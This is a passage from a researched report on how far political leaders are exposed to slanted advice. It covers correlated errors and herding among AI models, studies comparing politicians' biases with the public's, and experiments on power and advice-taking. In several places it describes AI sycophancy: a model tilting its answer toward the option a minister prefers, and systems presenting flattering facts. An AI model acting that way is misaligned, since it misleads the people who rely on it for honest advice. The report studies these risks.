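| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

The researchers did not choose when the advisers would agree, so the unanimous mistakes may have involved people whose profiles were especially misleading, which could account for part of the difference. Unanimity also helped participants who had started with the wrong answer. On the income question, they switched to the right answer 90% of the time when all three advisers gave it, compared with 46% when only two did. Unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones, so following them more closely was generally sensible.

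Three advisers led to slightly better predictions than one on income and dating, but five brought no further gain. Participants reported little pressure from the AI, with average ratings below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and adding human faces, names and a chatty tone did not make them follow the advice more. Most participants probably followed the majority because they thought it was likely to be right. These results may differ from those of Song and colleagues because the questions were different. People can treat agreement as evidence about a stranger's income, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they should like self-driving cars.

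### When agreement carries no information

People also rely on agreement when it is no sign of accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave everyone an overall verdict. Some participants also saw two further verdicts from the same model, one based only on photographs and one only on the car's specifications. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed.

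When people saw that the partial verdicts agreed, they trusted the overall verdict more. They followed correct advice 80% of the time instead of 71%, but overruled wrong advice only 25% of the time instead of 37.5%. Seeing the partial verdicts disagree had no effect. The extra trust raised accuracy slightly because the AI was right more often than the participants were, but it did not help them tell good advice from bad.

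Participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative, because nobody told them and they never learned which of their answers were right. Similarly, a leader who sees three sources agree usually doesn't know how often they agree on false claims.

The value of agreement depends on whether the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose a minister asks three advisers whether a supplier will deliver on time. She starts out thinking that yes and no are equally likely, and each adviser is right 70% of the time. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.3³ = 0.027. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore:

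0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 93%

If the advisers are three copies of one AI model that always give the same answer, that answer is right 70% of the time, as often as one copy's answer would be. A minister who treats them as independent would think her risk of being wrong was 7% when it was really 30%.

Different AI models fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the three models act like copies on half of all questions, because of something they have in common, and judge independently on the other half. Three independent advisers would agree on 37% of questions (0.343 + 0.027), so the calculation becomes:

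(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.343) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.37) ≈ 76%

When three models share half their judgments, most of the value of asking all three is thus lost. The calculation also suggests a rough test for shared mistakes. Independent advisers of this quality would disagree on most questions, so advisers who are often wrong but rarely disagree are probably making the same mistakes.

### Why AI systems make the same mistakes

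Companies train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, so models from different companies can learn the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. On one set of questions, two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same answer almost every time they were both wrong. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so a leader who buys better models will get fewer errors, but the models may not be more independent of each other.

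On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them, but it was often outvoted. Someone who doesn't know which model is best may still do better with a vote than with a model picked at random. Many of the shared errors came from attractive wrong options that might have fooled human lawyers too.

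Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. Some of the correlation may also come from questions with surprising answers, which nearly every forecaster gets wrong. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that three AI forecasts are worth much less than three forecasts from people who worked separately.

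AI systems can also copy one another when they see each other's answers. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), thousands of AI agents read the lyrics of new songs and decided which to recommend. Only some could see how many recommendations each song already had. The researchers ran the experiment with 13 models, starting the counts at zero in each run. When agents could see the counts, different songs became popular in different runs. The first 30 agents' choices usually predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who judged it alone did.

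Most of the models herded more than people did in an earlier music-download experiment, though those people could listen to the songs. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level in one version of the test. Today's strongest models may therefore herd less than the average model in the study.

Psychologists' explanations of conformity don't transfer neatly to these results. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that social pressure has no meaningful equivalent for a language model, and finds that how much a model conforms depends on which answer the others favour. An AI model might repeat a wrong answer simply because that answer appears many times in its input.

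An ally also seems to do less for AI models than for people. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer from seven supposed participants. The models switched to it 13.3% of the time, or 17.4% when the prompt described the others as fellow AI assistants. These rates are lower than Asch's, and telling the models to reason step by step cut the 13.3% to 6.7%. But adding a dissenter from the majority's own group who gave the correct answer made almost no difference. If a leader's AI tool has several agents discuss a question before reporting their conclusion, one agent that notices an error may not be enough to correct the others.

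The leader would see only the conclusion, perhaps with a note that all the agents agreed. Second opinions protect her better if the advisers answer separately and tend to make different mistakes. Using human advisers doesn't guarantee either condition. Suppose a minister's economist, lawyer and press officer each ask the same model about a contract, and each presents the model's answer at a meeting as a professional opinion. The minister hears three experts agree and cannot tell that their opinions all came from one model. If they also told the model which option she preferred, it may have tilted its answer towards that option, so their advice may partly repeat her own view.

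## Whether politicians and officials are less biased than the public

Most participants in the experiments on persuasion, AI sycophancy and conformity were students or paid volunteers. Politicians and officials differ from these participants in ways that could make them harder to mislead. A large enough difference would undermine the second premise of the case that leaders are exposed, which is that ability, experience and office do not protect them.

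Most research on this question compares biases (consistent errors of judgment), and only some of it measures influence directly. The two are related because if a minister chooses differently when the same facts are worded differently, whoever words them can affect her choice.

### Why office might protect people, and why it might not

Voters, parties and civil services choose people partly for their ability. Those who reach high office then get years of practice at reading evidence and dealing with people who want something from them. Many specialise in a subject, and most have staff who can check facts. They can also lose their jobs over bad decisions.

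These advantages may be smaller than they look. Experience in one field doesn't reliably improve judgment in another, and a minister can move from transport to health overnight. Parties and voters reward loyalty and consistency as well as accuracy, so she may gain more from defending her party's position than from finding out whether it is right. She also has to make many decisions in a hurry.

Expertise can make politicians worse at listening. Pereira and Öhberg (2021) ran two experiments with Swedish politicians. Those with more expertise in a subject were more likely to dismiss appeals from voters who disagreed with them, whichever side they were on, and less likely to accept that the opposing view might be the majority's. In the second experiment, making politicians feel like experts raised their confidence, as flattery seems to do with chief executives. A health specialist may have good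 grounds for thinking a voter is wrong about hospitals, but she can't tell from that knowledge how many voters agree with him.

### What 162 comparisons found

The broadest evidence comes from *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, a 2022 meta-analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer. He collected paired experiments on ordinary people and on "elites", meaning current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and similar people. The experiments included 162 treatments, such as a different wording or an extra piece of information, and Kertzer compared each treatment's effect on elites with its effect on the public.

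The two effects differed significantly in 39 of 162 cases (24%). But with that many tests, about eight differences would look significant by chance even if none were real. After Kertzer applied a standard correction for this, 19 (11.7%) remained significant.

He also compared the foreign policy opinions of leaders and the public on 1,504 matched survey questions. In the raw data, the correlation between the two groups' views ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year. After he adjusted for demographic differences between the groups, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the gap in opinion therefore seems to reflect the kind of people who become leaders rather than the effect of holding office.

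Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, checked how well these results held up. They removed 23 treatments that they considered placebos, non-political, or checks that participants had taken in the material, and combined similar treatments from the same study. Of the remaining 90 comparisons, 21 (23%) showed a significant difference after correction. This was double the original share, but elites and the public still did not differ significantly in most cases. The replication also confirmed that the two groups tend to hold similar opinions.

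A more serious problem was that few of the treatments clearly moved either group. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public, and 30 on elites. If both groups ignore a message, their responses match, but that doesn't show which group is easier to influence. When neither group clearly responded, the difference between them was significant only 7% of the time. Of the 30 treatments that clearly moved elites, 63% had a significantly different effect on the public.

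That 63% probably exaggerates how often the groups differ. In a small sample, an effect has to look large to reach statistical significance, so selecting treatments with significant effects on elites favours cases where chance inflated those effects and, with them, the gap between elites and the public. The percentage also counts differences in either direction, including treatments that moved elites more than the public. It is a reason to doubt that the two groups respond alike, but it doesn't show that elites are less easily influenced.

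### Why finding no difference does not show equality

Suppose a slanted briefing raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points among citizens but only 5 among legislators, so that legislators really are half as easy to sway. Researchers test it on 1,000 citizens and 100 legislators, and half of each group reads the briefing. If about half of the people in each group support the policy, the standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in each estimate) are:

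citizens: √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 3.2 points

legislators: √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 10 points

difference between the two effects: √(3.2² + 10²) ≈ 10.5 points

The researchers would need to observe a difference of about 21 points (1.96 × 10.5) to call it significant. The two groups differ by a factor of two, but the true difference is only 5 points, so the researchers would find a significant difference only about 8% of the time.

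Testing more citizens would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of legislators. To show that the groups are roughly equal, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter and measure precisely enough to rule out anything larger. Few studies of politicians have enough participants to do that. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average study in political science has only an 11% chance of detecting the effect it tests for.

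A paired experiment on sanctions has the same difficulty. In *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, Peez asked 253 staff in the US executive branch and 1,004 members of the public whether they supported more sanctions on Russia. Some first learned that 80% of the public supported them. This raised support by 15.6 points among the public but only 8.3 points among the staff. At first sight, officials seem about half as likely as other people to follow a majority.

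But if half of each group saw the poll, the margin of error on that 7.3-point gap is about 13 points, so the officials might have been just as responsive as the public. Fewer of them were also left to persuade, because 68% of officials supported more sanctions without seeing the poll, compared with 55% of the public. Among those who would otherwise not have supported more sanctions, the poll persuaded about 26% of officials and 35% of the public. The gaps also shrank when Peez compared the officials with citizens of similar backgrounds. And responding to the poll may not be a sign of bias, since taking account of public opinion can be part of an official's job.

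Whether leaders are exposed to influence depends partly on whether they are biased at all, not just on how they compare with the public. A sample too small to show which group is more biased can still show that politicians respond strongly to something that should make no difference.

### How legislators handle risks and losses

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same decision tasks to serving legislators and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. One was the "Asian disease" problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised to study framing, the effect of wording on how people choose between the same options. In the standard version, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving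 nobody. Other participants see the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first.

In a second task, on sunk costs, the government had put $500 million into a loan scheme for small businesses and got back less than officials had projected. The department in charge now wanted another $100 million to rescue the scheme. The "sunk cost fallacy" is to keep spending on something because of what one has already spent on it. The study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give these results:

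| Choice | Legislators | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble when the wording was about gains | 41% | 36% |
| Took the gamble when the wording was about losses | 80% | 71% |
| Extended a scheme that was $50 million short | 86% | 72% |
| Extended a scheme that was $200 million short | 81% | 70% |

Changing the wording moved legislators by 39 points and citizens by 35. With only 154 legislators, the study can't show whether they were slightly more or less affected than citizens, but it does show that the wording affected them substantially. This is worrying for anyone who reads summaries written with AI, because the slant that the JANUS experiments measured in AI summaries was also largely in the wording.

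In the loan task, 84% of the 382 legislators and 71% of citizens voted to extend the scheme, and legislators were more willing to do so in all three countries. Sheffer and colleagues see this as a stronger tendency to keep spending on something that is failing. In Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, two of them suggest that the same bias may help explain why governments pursue obsolete infrastructure projects and escalate failing wars.

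The loan task does not isolate that bias, however. The department projected that the extra $100 million would come back in full, along with the missing $50 million or $200 million. Anyone who believed this had a good reason to vote yes, whatever the government had already spent. If past losses were driving the decision, a larger loss should have made people more willing to continue, but the size of the loss made no significant difference. The task may instead measure trust in a forecast from a department whose previous forecast had failed. In that case, the legislators were more trusting than the public, which would be at least as relevant to whether advisers can mislead them.

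Legislators were also more likely than citizens to stay with whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. Preferring existing policy can be sensible when change is costly, but here the preference depended on how the policy was labelled. An adviser could take advantage of this by describing her favoured option as "continuing the current approach".

The study also tested whether accountability helps, using a version of the loan task in which an election was a month away and reporters were asking how the legislator would vote. The added pressure made no clear difference to legislators. With it, 81% backed the extension, compared with 86% without it. Imagining a reporter's question is much milder than facing one, so this is only weak evidence that accountability doesn't help.

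### Mixed results from Dutch councillors

Researchers tested 211 elected politicians from larger Dutch municipalities and 260 students on the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. Participants read about Vera, a woman whose description suggested a feminist, and ranked three statements by likelihood: that she worked at a bank, that she was active in the feminist movement, and that she did both. "Both" can't be more likely than either one, yet 72% of the politicians ranked it above at least one of them.

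Someone answering at random would make this error 67% of the time, because four of the six possible rankings contain it. The ranking that the stereotype predicts is better evidence. About 30% of the politicians put feminist first, feminist bank employee second and bank employee last, compared with the 17% expected by chance. The stereotype apparently influenced some of them, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

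The other tasks also gave mixed results:

- **Headlines.** Politicians correctly thought it more likely that their town would make national headlines for any reason than because of a terrorist attack on a public holiday. Students did too, which may mean that the task was too easy to reveal the bias.
- **Earthquakes.** They rated an earthquake in the province of Groningen as more likely than a natural disaster anywhere in the eastern half of the country. The result was only borderline significant, and since gas extraction causes Groningen's earthquakes, some participants may not have counted them as natural.
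- **Public nuisance.** Politicians gave equal budgets to dealing with 23 troublemakers and with 53. When the researchers asked whether the number should affect the budget, they said it should.

The nuisance task suggests that giving politicians a second number for comparison might help, because they knew that scale mattered but overlooked it when they saw only one number. Students did give the larger group more money, but the difference between students and politicians was not statistically significant. Experience, expertise, education and mathematical skill made no clear difference to the politicians' results, though the sample was too small to rule out moderate effects.

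### When the evidence contradicts a politician's views

Motivated reasoning means interpreting evidence so that it supports a conclusion one already prefers. In November 2014 researchers invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take tests of it, and 954 did. Two years later they gave the same tests to 1,006 ordinary Danes.

In one experiment, councillors saw how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with two schools, and had to say which school did better. The satisfaction rates were 84% and 75%, but councillors had to work these out themselves. When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, and their ideology made no clear difference. Other councillors saw the same numbers for a public school and a private one. A similar experiment used road maintenance.

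With these labels, ideology strongly affected the answers. Between 84% and 98% of the councillors with the strongest views answered correctly when the figures favoured the kind of supplier they preferred, but only 38% to 61% did when the figures went against their preference. The bottom of that range is below the 50% expected from guessing. Ordinary Danes showed a similar though slightly weaker pattern, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

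The question was which school did better according to the figures shown, so outside knowledge should not have affected the answer, even though a councillor with long experience of good public schools might reasonably doubt a single table that favours a private one.

In a third experiment, more evidence did not appear to reduce the bias, though the researchers had expected it to. Councillors saw one, three or five sets of results from public and private rehabilitation centres, all pointing the same way. When the private centre was better, the gap in accuracy between councillors who favoured private provision and those who favoured public provision grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the evidence increased. This was mainly because councillors who liked the result interpreted it more accurately, while those who disliked it hardly changed. The increase was statistically clear in only one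 comparison, so the experiment does not firmly show that extra evidence made the bias worse.

This differs from the AI persuasion experiments, in which systems that made more factual claims persuaded people more, possibly because many participants in those experiments had weak opinions, while Danish councillors argue about public services all the time. On a subject like that, a minister might resist an AI system that presented many facts against her position. She would be much less likely to resist a sycophantic system that presented many facts in its favour, because she would not want to find fault with them.

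Politicians can also set aside their principles to help their party. *Elitism versus Populism* (Bram, 2025) reports five experiments with about 300 American state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public. Three of the experiments asked about policies that would weaken the other party, and varied only whether the participant's own party was in the majority. Politicians expressed more respect than the public did for the rights of political minorities when the questions were abstract, but they were about as willing as the public to entrench their own party's power when they faced specific choices that could help it.

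This tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, people who saw their opponents as especially threatening, and politicians in highly competitive districts. The last group is a problem for the argument that accountability protects judgment, because voters can most easily remove these politicians. A politician who fears losing an election has a reason to care about winning, but not always about being fair or correct.

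### When politicians respond well to evidence

Legislators are not persuaded by everyone who brings them information. In *Limits of Lobbying*, three lobbyists in two American state legislatures gave expert information about pending bills to randomly chosen legislators. The researchers measured whether the legislators publicly supported the bills by co-sponsoring them or posting on social media. The four experiments produced no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise had any influence. The same kind of information did have an effect when it came from a member of the legislature's staff.

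These legislators were dealing with real bills, so this is better evidence than a survey about hypothetical cases. Their caution was sensible, because a lobbyist has an interest in the outcome and a staff member usually doesn't. But they seem to have judged the information largely by who delivered it. That works well when the staff's information is sound, but the same habit would make a legislator less wary of a slanted argument that reached her through a trusted aide.

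Learning about voters can also correct politicians' mistakes. PoliSciData describes a field experiment in which researchers encouraged Swiss representatives to meet a more balanced range of voters at political events. The representatives then judged public opinion more accurately.

Learning the correct facts does not always change a politician's opinions. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, the political scientist Adam Thal discusses his finding that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially. Correcting the error hardly changed their policy views. This could be stubbornness, but it does not necessarily show a failure to learn, because a legislator who wants to help poor families may reasonably want to do so whether 30% or 40% of families are struggling.

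### Foreign policy elites misjudge the public

Knowing what voters think is a basic part of a politician's job. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) tested how well leaders do this, using seven pairs of American surveys from between 2004 and 2024. They compared 4,852 foreign policy leaders' estimates of public support for 24 policies with the answers of 13,687 members of the public. The leaders included officials, congressional staff, academics, journalists and think-tank experts.

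The leaders' average estimate of public support was close to the truth on only one of the 24 questions. Their estimates were almost unrelated to actual support (a correlation of 0.06), whereas similar studies of domestic issues have found correlations between 0.58 and 0.97. The leaders mostly thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. On average, 80% of them underestimated support for policies that involved the United States more deeply in the world, and 93% overestimated support for policies that turned inward.

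In domestic politics, leaders tend to assume the public shares their own views. In foreign policy they seem to rely on a stereotype of an isolationist public, so even leaders who supported an international policy underestimated how many voters agreed with them. Kertzer and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that such misjudgments have affected real decisions. The Clinton administration withdrew from Somalia after the deaths of American soldiers in 1993 because officials presumed the public would turn against the mission, although polls showed more willingness to continue than they assumed.

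The researchers also ran an experiment in 2018 about a possible American military intervention in Africa. Public support for the intervention was 19 points higher when NATO, the Western military alliance, supported it than when NATO opposed it. Leaders responded to NATO's position about as much as the public did, but they thought NATO's position would change public support by only 4 points. They underestimated public support by about 15 points more than the public itself did. Political and government experience did not consistently make leaders more accurate, and the most educated respondents made the largest errors.

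Politicians are not always worse than voters at judging public opinion. Kertzer and colleagues note that an earlier study of domestic issues in four countries found that politicians were more accurate than citizens. Experience may help when politicians hear from voters often and learn from their mistakes at elections. It may help much less in foreign policy, where colleagues can repeat the same stereotype for years without anyone testing it.

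An adviser could exploit a mistake like this without lying. If a minister already believes that voters oppose foreign commitments, a couple of true stories about angry constituents may be enough to convince her she is right. Kertzer and colleagues suggest that leaders' stereotypes also affect which polls they believe, so correct figures in the same briefing may not change her mind.

### From a short survey to months of advice

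The evidence gives little support to the idea that holding office makes people immune to bias, but most of it comes from short surveys about invented situations. The Danish councillors, for example, answered questions about made-up schools, so their choices had no effect on real pupils. When making a real decision, a politician might take more care, ask an official to check the figures, or hear an objection from a colleague. She might also be more tired, rushed and worried about her party than when she answered the survey. None of these comparisons tested time pressure, which is one of the main reasons to expect politicians to do badly.

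The samples also contain few top leaders. Most local councillors in Denmark and the Netherlands hold the job part-time, and even the national legislators in the study by Sheffer and colleagues mostly lack the power of a prime minister or a general. About 39% of the invited Danish councillors and about 20% of the Dutch ones took part. Guntermann and Lenz also note that staff may sometimes have filled in surveys meant for politicians.

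The largest gap is that none of these studies followed a leader and an adviser over time. A survey researcher is a stranger who asks everyone the same questions, whereas an adviser can learn which arguments a minister finds convincing, choose which problems reach her desk and build trust on small matters before a large one arises. The lobbying experiments suggest that this kind of trust affects whether information has any influence, but they did not measure how it develops. Someone who resists a single misleading table might still accept many slightly biased answers from an assistant that has usually been right.

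A minister who works with the same adviser for a year can also compare the adviser's old forecasts with what happened, and stop listening if they were wrong. This works for forecasts of next month's unemployment figures. But if the advice is about a reactor that takes ten years to build, she will probably have left office before anyone can tell whether it was good.

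## How holding power changes the use of advice

Some experiments suggest that feeling powerful makes people rely less on advice, whether it is good or bad. This might protect leaders from advice from a slanted AI system, but that protection is hard to reconcile with the evidence that flattery affects chief executives.

### Measuring how much advice people use

In a typical experiment, people estimate a number, see an adviser's estimate, and then give a final answer. Researchers calculate how far each person moved towards the advice:

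weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a minister thinks a bridge will cost £100 million. An engineer tells her it will cost £180 million, and she raises her estimate to £120 million. Her weight of advice is (120 − 100) ÷ (180 − 100) = 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she had ignored the engineer, and 1 would mean she had adopted his figure.

People usually give advice too little weight. If two people know about equally much, averaging their estimates (a weight of 0.5) is a good rule, because their errors often partly cancel out. If the bridge really costs £140 million, the minister and the engineer are each wrong by £40 million, and their average is right. If she gives the engineer's estimate a weight of only 0.25, her revised estimate is still £20 million too low. But a low weight is sensible if the adviser knows less than she does or wants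 to mislead her.

### Power, confidence and discounted advice

See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, tested whether power lowers this weight. Their first study surveyed 208 people about to start a graduate business degree, most of whom still worked full-time. Participants rated their own power and confidence at work, and about four colleagues of each participant rated how open that person was to other people's input. On average, participants were 28 years old and had seven direct reports, so few were leaders in the sense used here.

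People who felt more powerful got slightly lower ratings from colleagues for taking advice. The correlation was only −0.09, which could easily be due to chance. It was still weak, at −0.12, but statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the colleagues had worked together, and whether colleagues considered the person a good leader. The last adjustment makes sense because people who like a colleague may rate that person highly on everything.

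In the second study, 63 students estimated tuition fees at seven American universities and then saw another student's answers. Students who generally felt powerful gave those answers less weight, with a correlation of −0.33.

The last two studies tested cause and effect by having people write about a time when they either had or lacked power. In one, 254 adults online estimated the value of jars of coins, and in the other, 126 students answered questions about tuition fees.

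| What people wrote about | Weight of advice, coins | Confidence before advice, coins (out of 7) | Weight of advice, tuition | Confidence before advice, tuition (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having power | 0.19 | 4.32 | 0.19 | 3.78 |
| Lacking power | 0.28 | 3.90 | 0.25 | 3.18 |
| Recent meals | 0.26 | 3.96 | not tested | not tested |

People who remembered having power gave advice about the coins over a quarter less weight than people who wrote about meals did. People who remembered lacking power gave it almost the same weight as the meals group.

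In the final study, the advice came from real students and varied in quality, so the researchers could also measure its effect on accuracy. People who had written about power were wrong by an average of $10,015 per university, compared with $8,748 for the others. A gap this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time if power had no effect, so the paper's claim that powerful people were less accurate is weakly supported. There is better evidence that they made poorer use of the advice. Always averaging their answer with the adviser's would have cut their average error by a further $1,542, compared with $498 for the other group.

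See and colleagues argue that power makes people more confident, and that confident people see less need for advice. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of power's effect on advice-taking comes through confidence. In the coin study, power's effect on confidence was 0.21 and confidence's effect on the weight given to advice was −0.03. Multiplying them gives about −0.006, or about an eighth of power's total effect of −0.05. The same calculation gives about a third in the workplace survey and about half in the two tuition studies. Confidence therefore seems to partly explain the effect, though the researchers only measured it and never varied it independently of power.

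These results, along with the small experiment in which remembering power made students conform less, are some evidence that holding office does protect leaders from influence. Someone who gives slanted advice a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.28 moves about a third less towards the wrong answer. But the same protection would also make them discount good advice. In the coin study and the first tuition study, the advice that people discounted was almost exactly right.

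### Do powerful people ignore experts too?

Tost, Gino and Larrick's *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (2012) reported much larger effects, and found that people who felt powerful ignored good and mediocre advisers alike. Their first experiment asked 107 students to guess people's weights from photographs. Those who had written about having power completely ignored the advice on 66% of their guesses, compared with 26% for those who had written about lacking it.

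The next two experiments also varied the adviser's ability. In one, the better adviser had done ten practice rounds with feedback. In the other, the better adviser was in the top 5% of earlier participants and the ordinary one was average. The table shows how often people ignored each kind of adviser completely.

| Task | Felt powerful, ordinary adviser | Felt powerful, better adviser | Felt powerless, ordinary adviser | Felt powerless, better adviser |
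|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing jars of coins | 68% | 76% | 23% | 9% |
| Guessing weights | 53% | 56% | 31% | 7% |

Tost and colleagues attribute this to competition. They argue that an expert's advice threatens a powerful person's standing, so she tries to prove that she knows better, which makes her more confident and less willing to listen. In their fourth experiment, all 202 participants wrote about having power. Those who expected to compete with their expert adviser afterwards ignored the advice on 39% of their guesses, compared with 15% for those who expected to cooperate.

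If this is right, a finance minister might dismiss her best economist because he is the best. But the evidence is in question because Harvard investigators concluded that Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers behind it, had committed research misconduct in studies from other papers. She denies this and argued that someone else had falsified the data, which the investigators found highly implausible. Credibility Lab, a group that works on making research more trustworthy, lists her case among known frauds and describes it as "altering spreadsheets". Her two co-authors told the Many Co-Authors project that she was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments on power and advice, and the project published this without vetting it.

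All this is a good reason not to rest a conclusion on the data in this paper, though it doesn't show that they are false. The size of the effects is another reason for caution. In both papers, people estimated the value of jars of coins after a similar writing task. Remembering having power rather than lacking it lowered the weight they gave to advice by 0.09 in the study by See and colleagues, and by 0.49 (from 0.63 to 0.14) in the one by Tost and colleagues. Some difference is unsurprising, because the participants in the first study were adults online and those in the second were students who could earn money for accuracy, but an effect more than five times as large is still hard to explain.

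Without this paper, the earlier one still supports the basic finding that power leads people to give advice less weight, because Gino was not one of its authors. The effect would then be modest and supported mainly by one group of researchers. New evidence would be needed for the claims that powerful people ignore experts as readily as novices, that competition leads them to discount advice, and that cooperation corrects this.

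### Remembering power and holding it

Writing about a powerful moment for two to five minutes is very different from running a ministry, and Tost and colleagues doubt that the two always have the same effect. Large offices and deferential staff constantly remind leaders of their authority. These reminders might keep the feeling of power alive, but leaders might also stop noticing them. Briefly recalling a powerful moment may also give people only a fragile sense of power, which an expert can easily threaten. A general who has commanded troops for twenty years may feel less threatened by a clever captain than a student fresh from the writing exercise feels by an expert.

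How powerful people feel can also differ from how much power they hold. *Power and Persuasion* (2017), a review of how power affects attitudes, cites research in which most people said they often felt powerful in everyday life, whether or not they held a powerful position. A minister with a small majority and a hostile treasury, on the other hand, may feel almost powerless. The experiments measure what happens when the feeling of power changes, so their results may apply more to a leader who has just won an election than to a typical leader on an ordinary day.

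The experiments also gave people advice they hadn't asked for. Tost and colleagues suspect that power would matter less when people request advice, because being able to summon an adviser confirms their status. A minister who types a question into an AI system has requested the answer. She may also read it before forming her own view, whereas the participants had already given a number. See and colleagues suggest that if the advice comes first, powerful people's final answers might be about as close to it as anyone else's. If both suggestions are right, power would protect leaders least when they ask an AI system for advice before forming a view, which is how they are most likely to use it.

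### Why timing matters

A feeling of power can also make people easier to persuade, depending on when they have it. In *The effects of message recipients' power before and after persuasion*, Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2007) first found that power increased confidence, then ran four more experiments on timing. They propose that power makes people surer of whatever is already on their minds. People who feel powerful before they get a message are surer of their existing opinion and see less need to pay attention. If they feel powerful after thinking about the message, they become surer of the thoughts it prompted.

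Suppose a health minister returns from a party conference where thousands cheered her, and finds a brief that argues against her plan to close a hospital. She skims it and keeps her plan. Now suppose she reads the brief before the conference and finds it convincing. The applause makes her more confident in that judgment, so she is more likely to change the plan. If she had found the brief weak, the same applause would have made her more certain that it was wrong.

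Power therefore offers less protection than the advice experiments suggest. A minister who skims a slanted brief may miss its flaws as well as its arguments. One who finds it convincing and then chairs a meeting where everyone defers to her may become more committed to its conclusion. The theory's prediction is less clear for someone who feels powerful all day, because she feels that way both before and after everything she reads.

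### Power as a responsibility

Some managers do take advice, perhaps partly because of how they think about their power. In *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017) distinguish between seeing power as a chance to do what one wants and seeing it as a duty to get things right. A chief executive, for example, can see the final say on a merger either way.

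They first surveyed 49 supervisors in Australia, Malaysia and Israel, and asked subordinates how readily each one took advice. Feeling more powerful was linked to taking less advice only among supervisors who saw their power mainly as an opportunity, not across the whole group. The sample was small, but these people supervised others in real jobs, and the result suggests that power alone doesn't make people take less advice.

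The second study was an experiment on people who held power at work in Chile and the Netherlands, with 199 in the final analysis. Half of the full sample had authority over 14 or more people. Participants estimated the price of a Caribbean holiday, a set of office furniture and an American business degree. Some then wrote about a time when their power had felt like a responsibility, and others about a time when it had felt like an opportunity. A third group wrote about their last working day. Finally, participants saw an expert's estimates and could revise their own.

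Those who had written about responsibility gave the expert 0.43 standard deviations more weight than those who had written about opportunity. They also gave the expert more weight than those who had described an ordinary day, but that difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Writing about opportunity made no clear difference compared with describing an ordinary day. De Wit and colleagues conclude that powerful people see their power as an opportunity by default, though a study of this size could easily have missed a small difference.

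In a third experiment, researchers made students "team captains" in the laboratory. They told some captains that they were responsible for the final decision and others that they had the opportunity to decide. The captains who were told they were responsible took more of a teammate's advice and thought it was more valuable, but they were no less confident in their own estimates. This differs from the account of See and colleagues, in which confidence links power to the use of advice. Leaders may therefore be able to stay confident in their own judgment and still take advice.

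Encouraging ministers to think about their responsibilities is easy and probably worthwhile. But the experts in the second study and the teammate in the third always gave the correct answer, so taking more advice could only help. A leader who values all advice more might also give more weight to a slanted summary. These experiments did not test whether a sense of responsibility makes people better at telling good advice from bad.

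### Why leaders might ignore advice but accept flattery

The evidence on advice suggests that powerful people are hard to influence. This seems to conflict with the evidence on flattery, which suggests that a few compliments a month can inflate a chief executive's opinion of herself.

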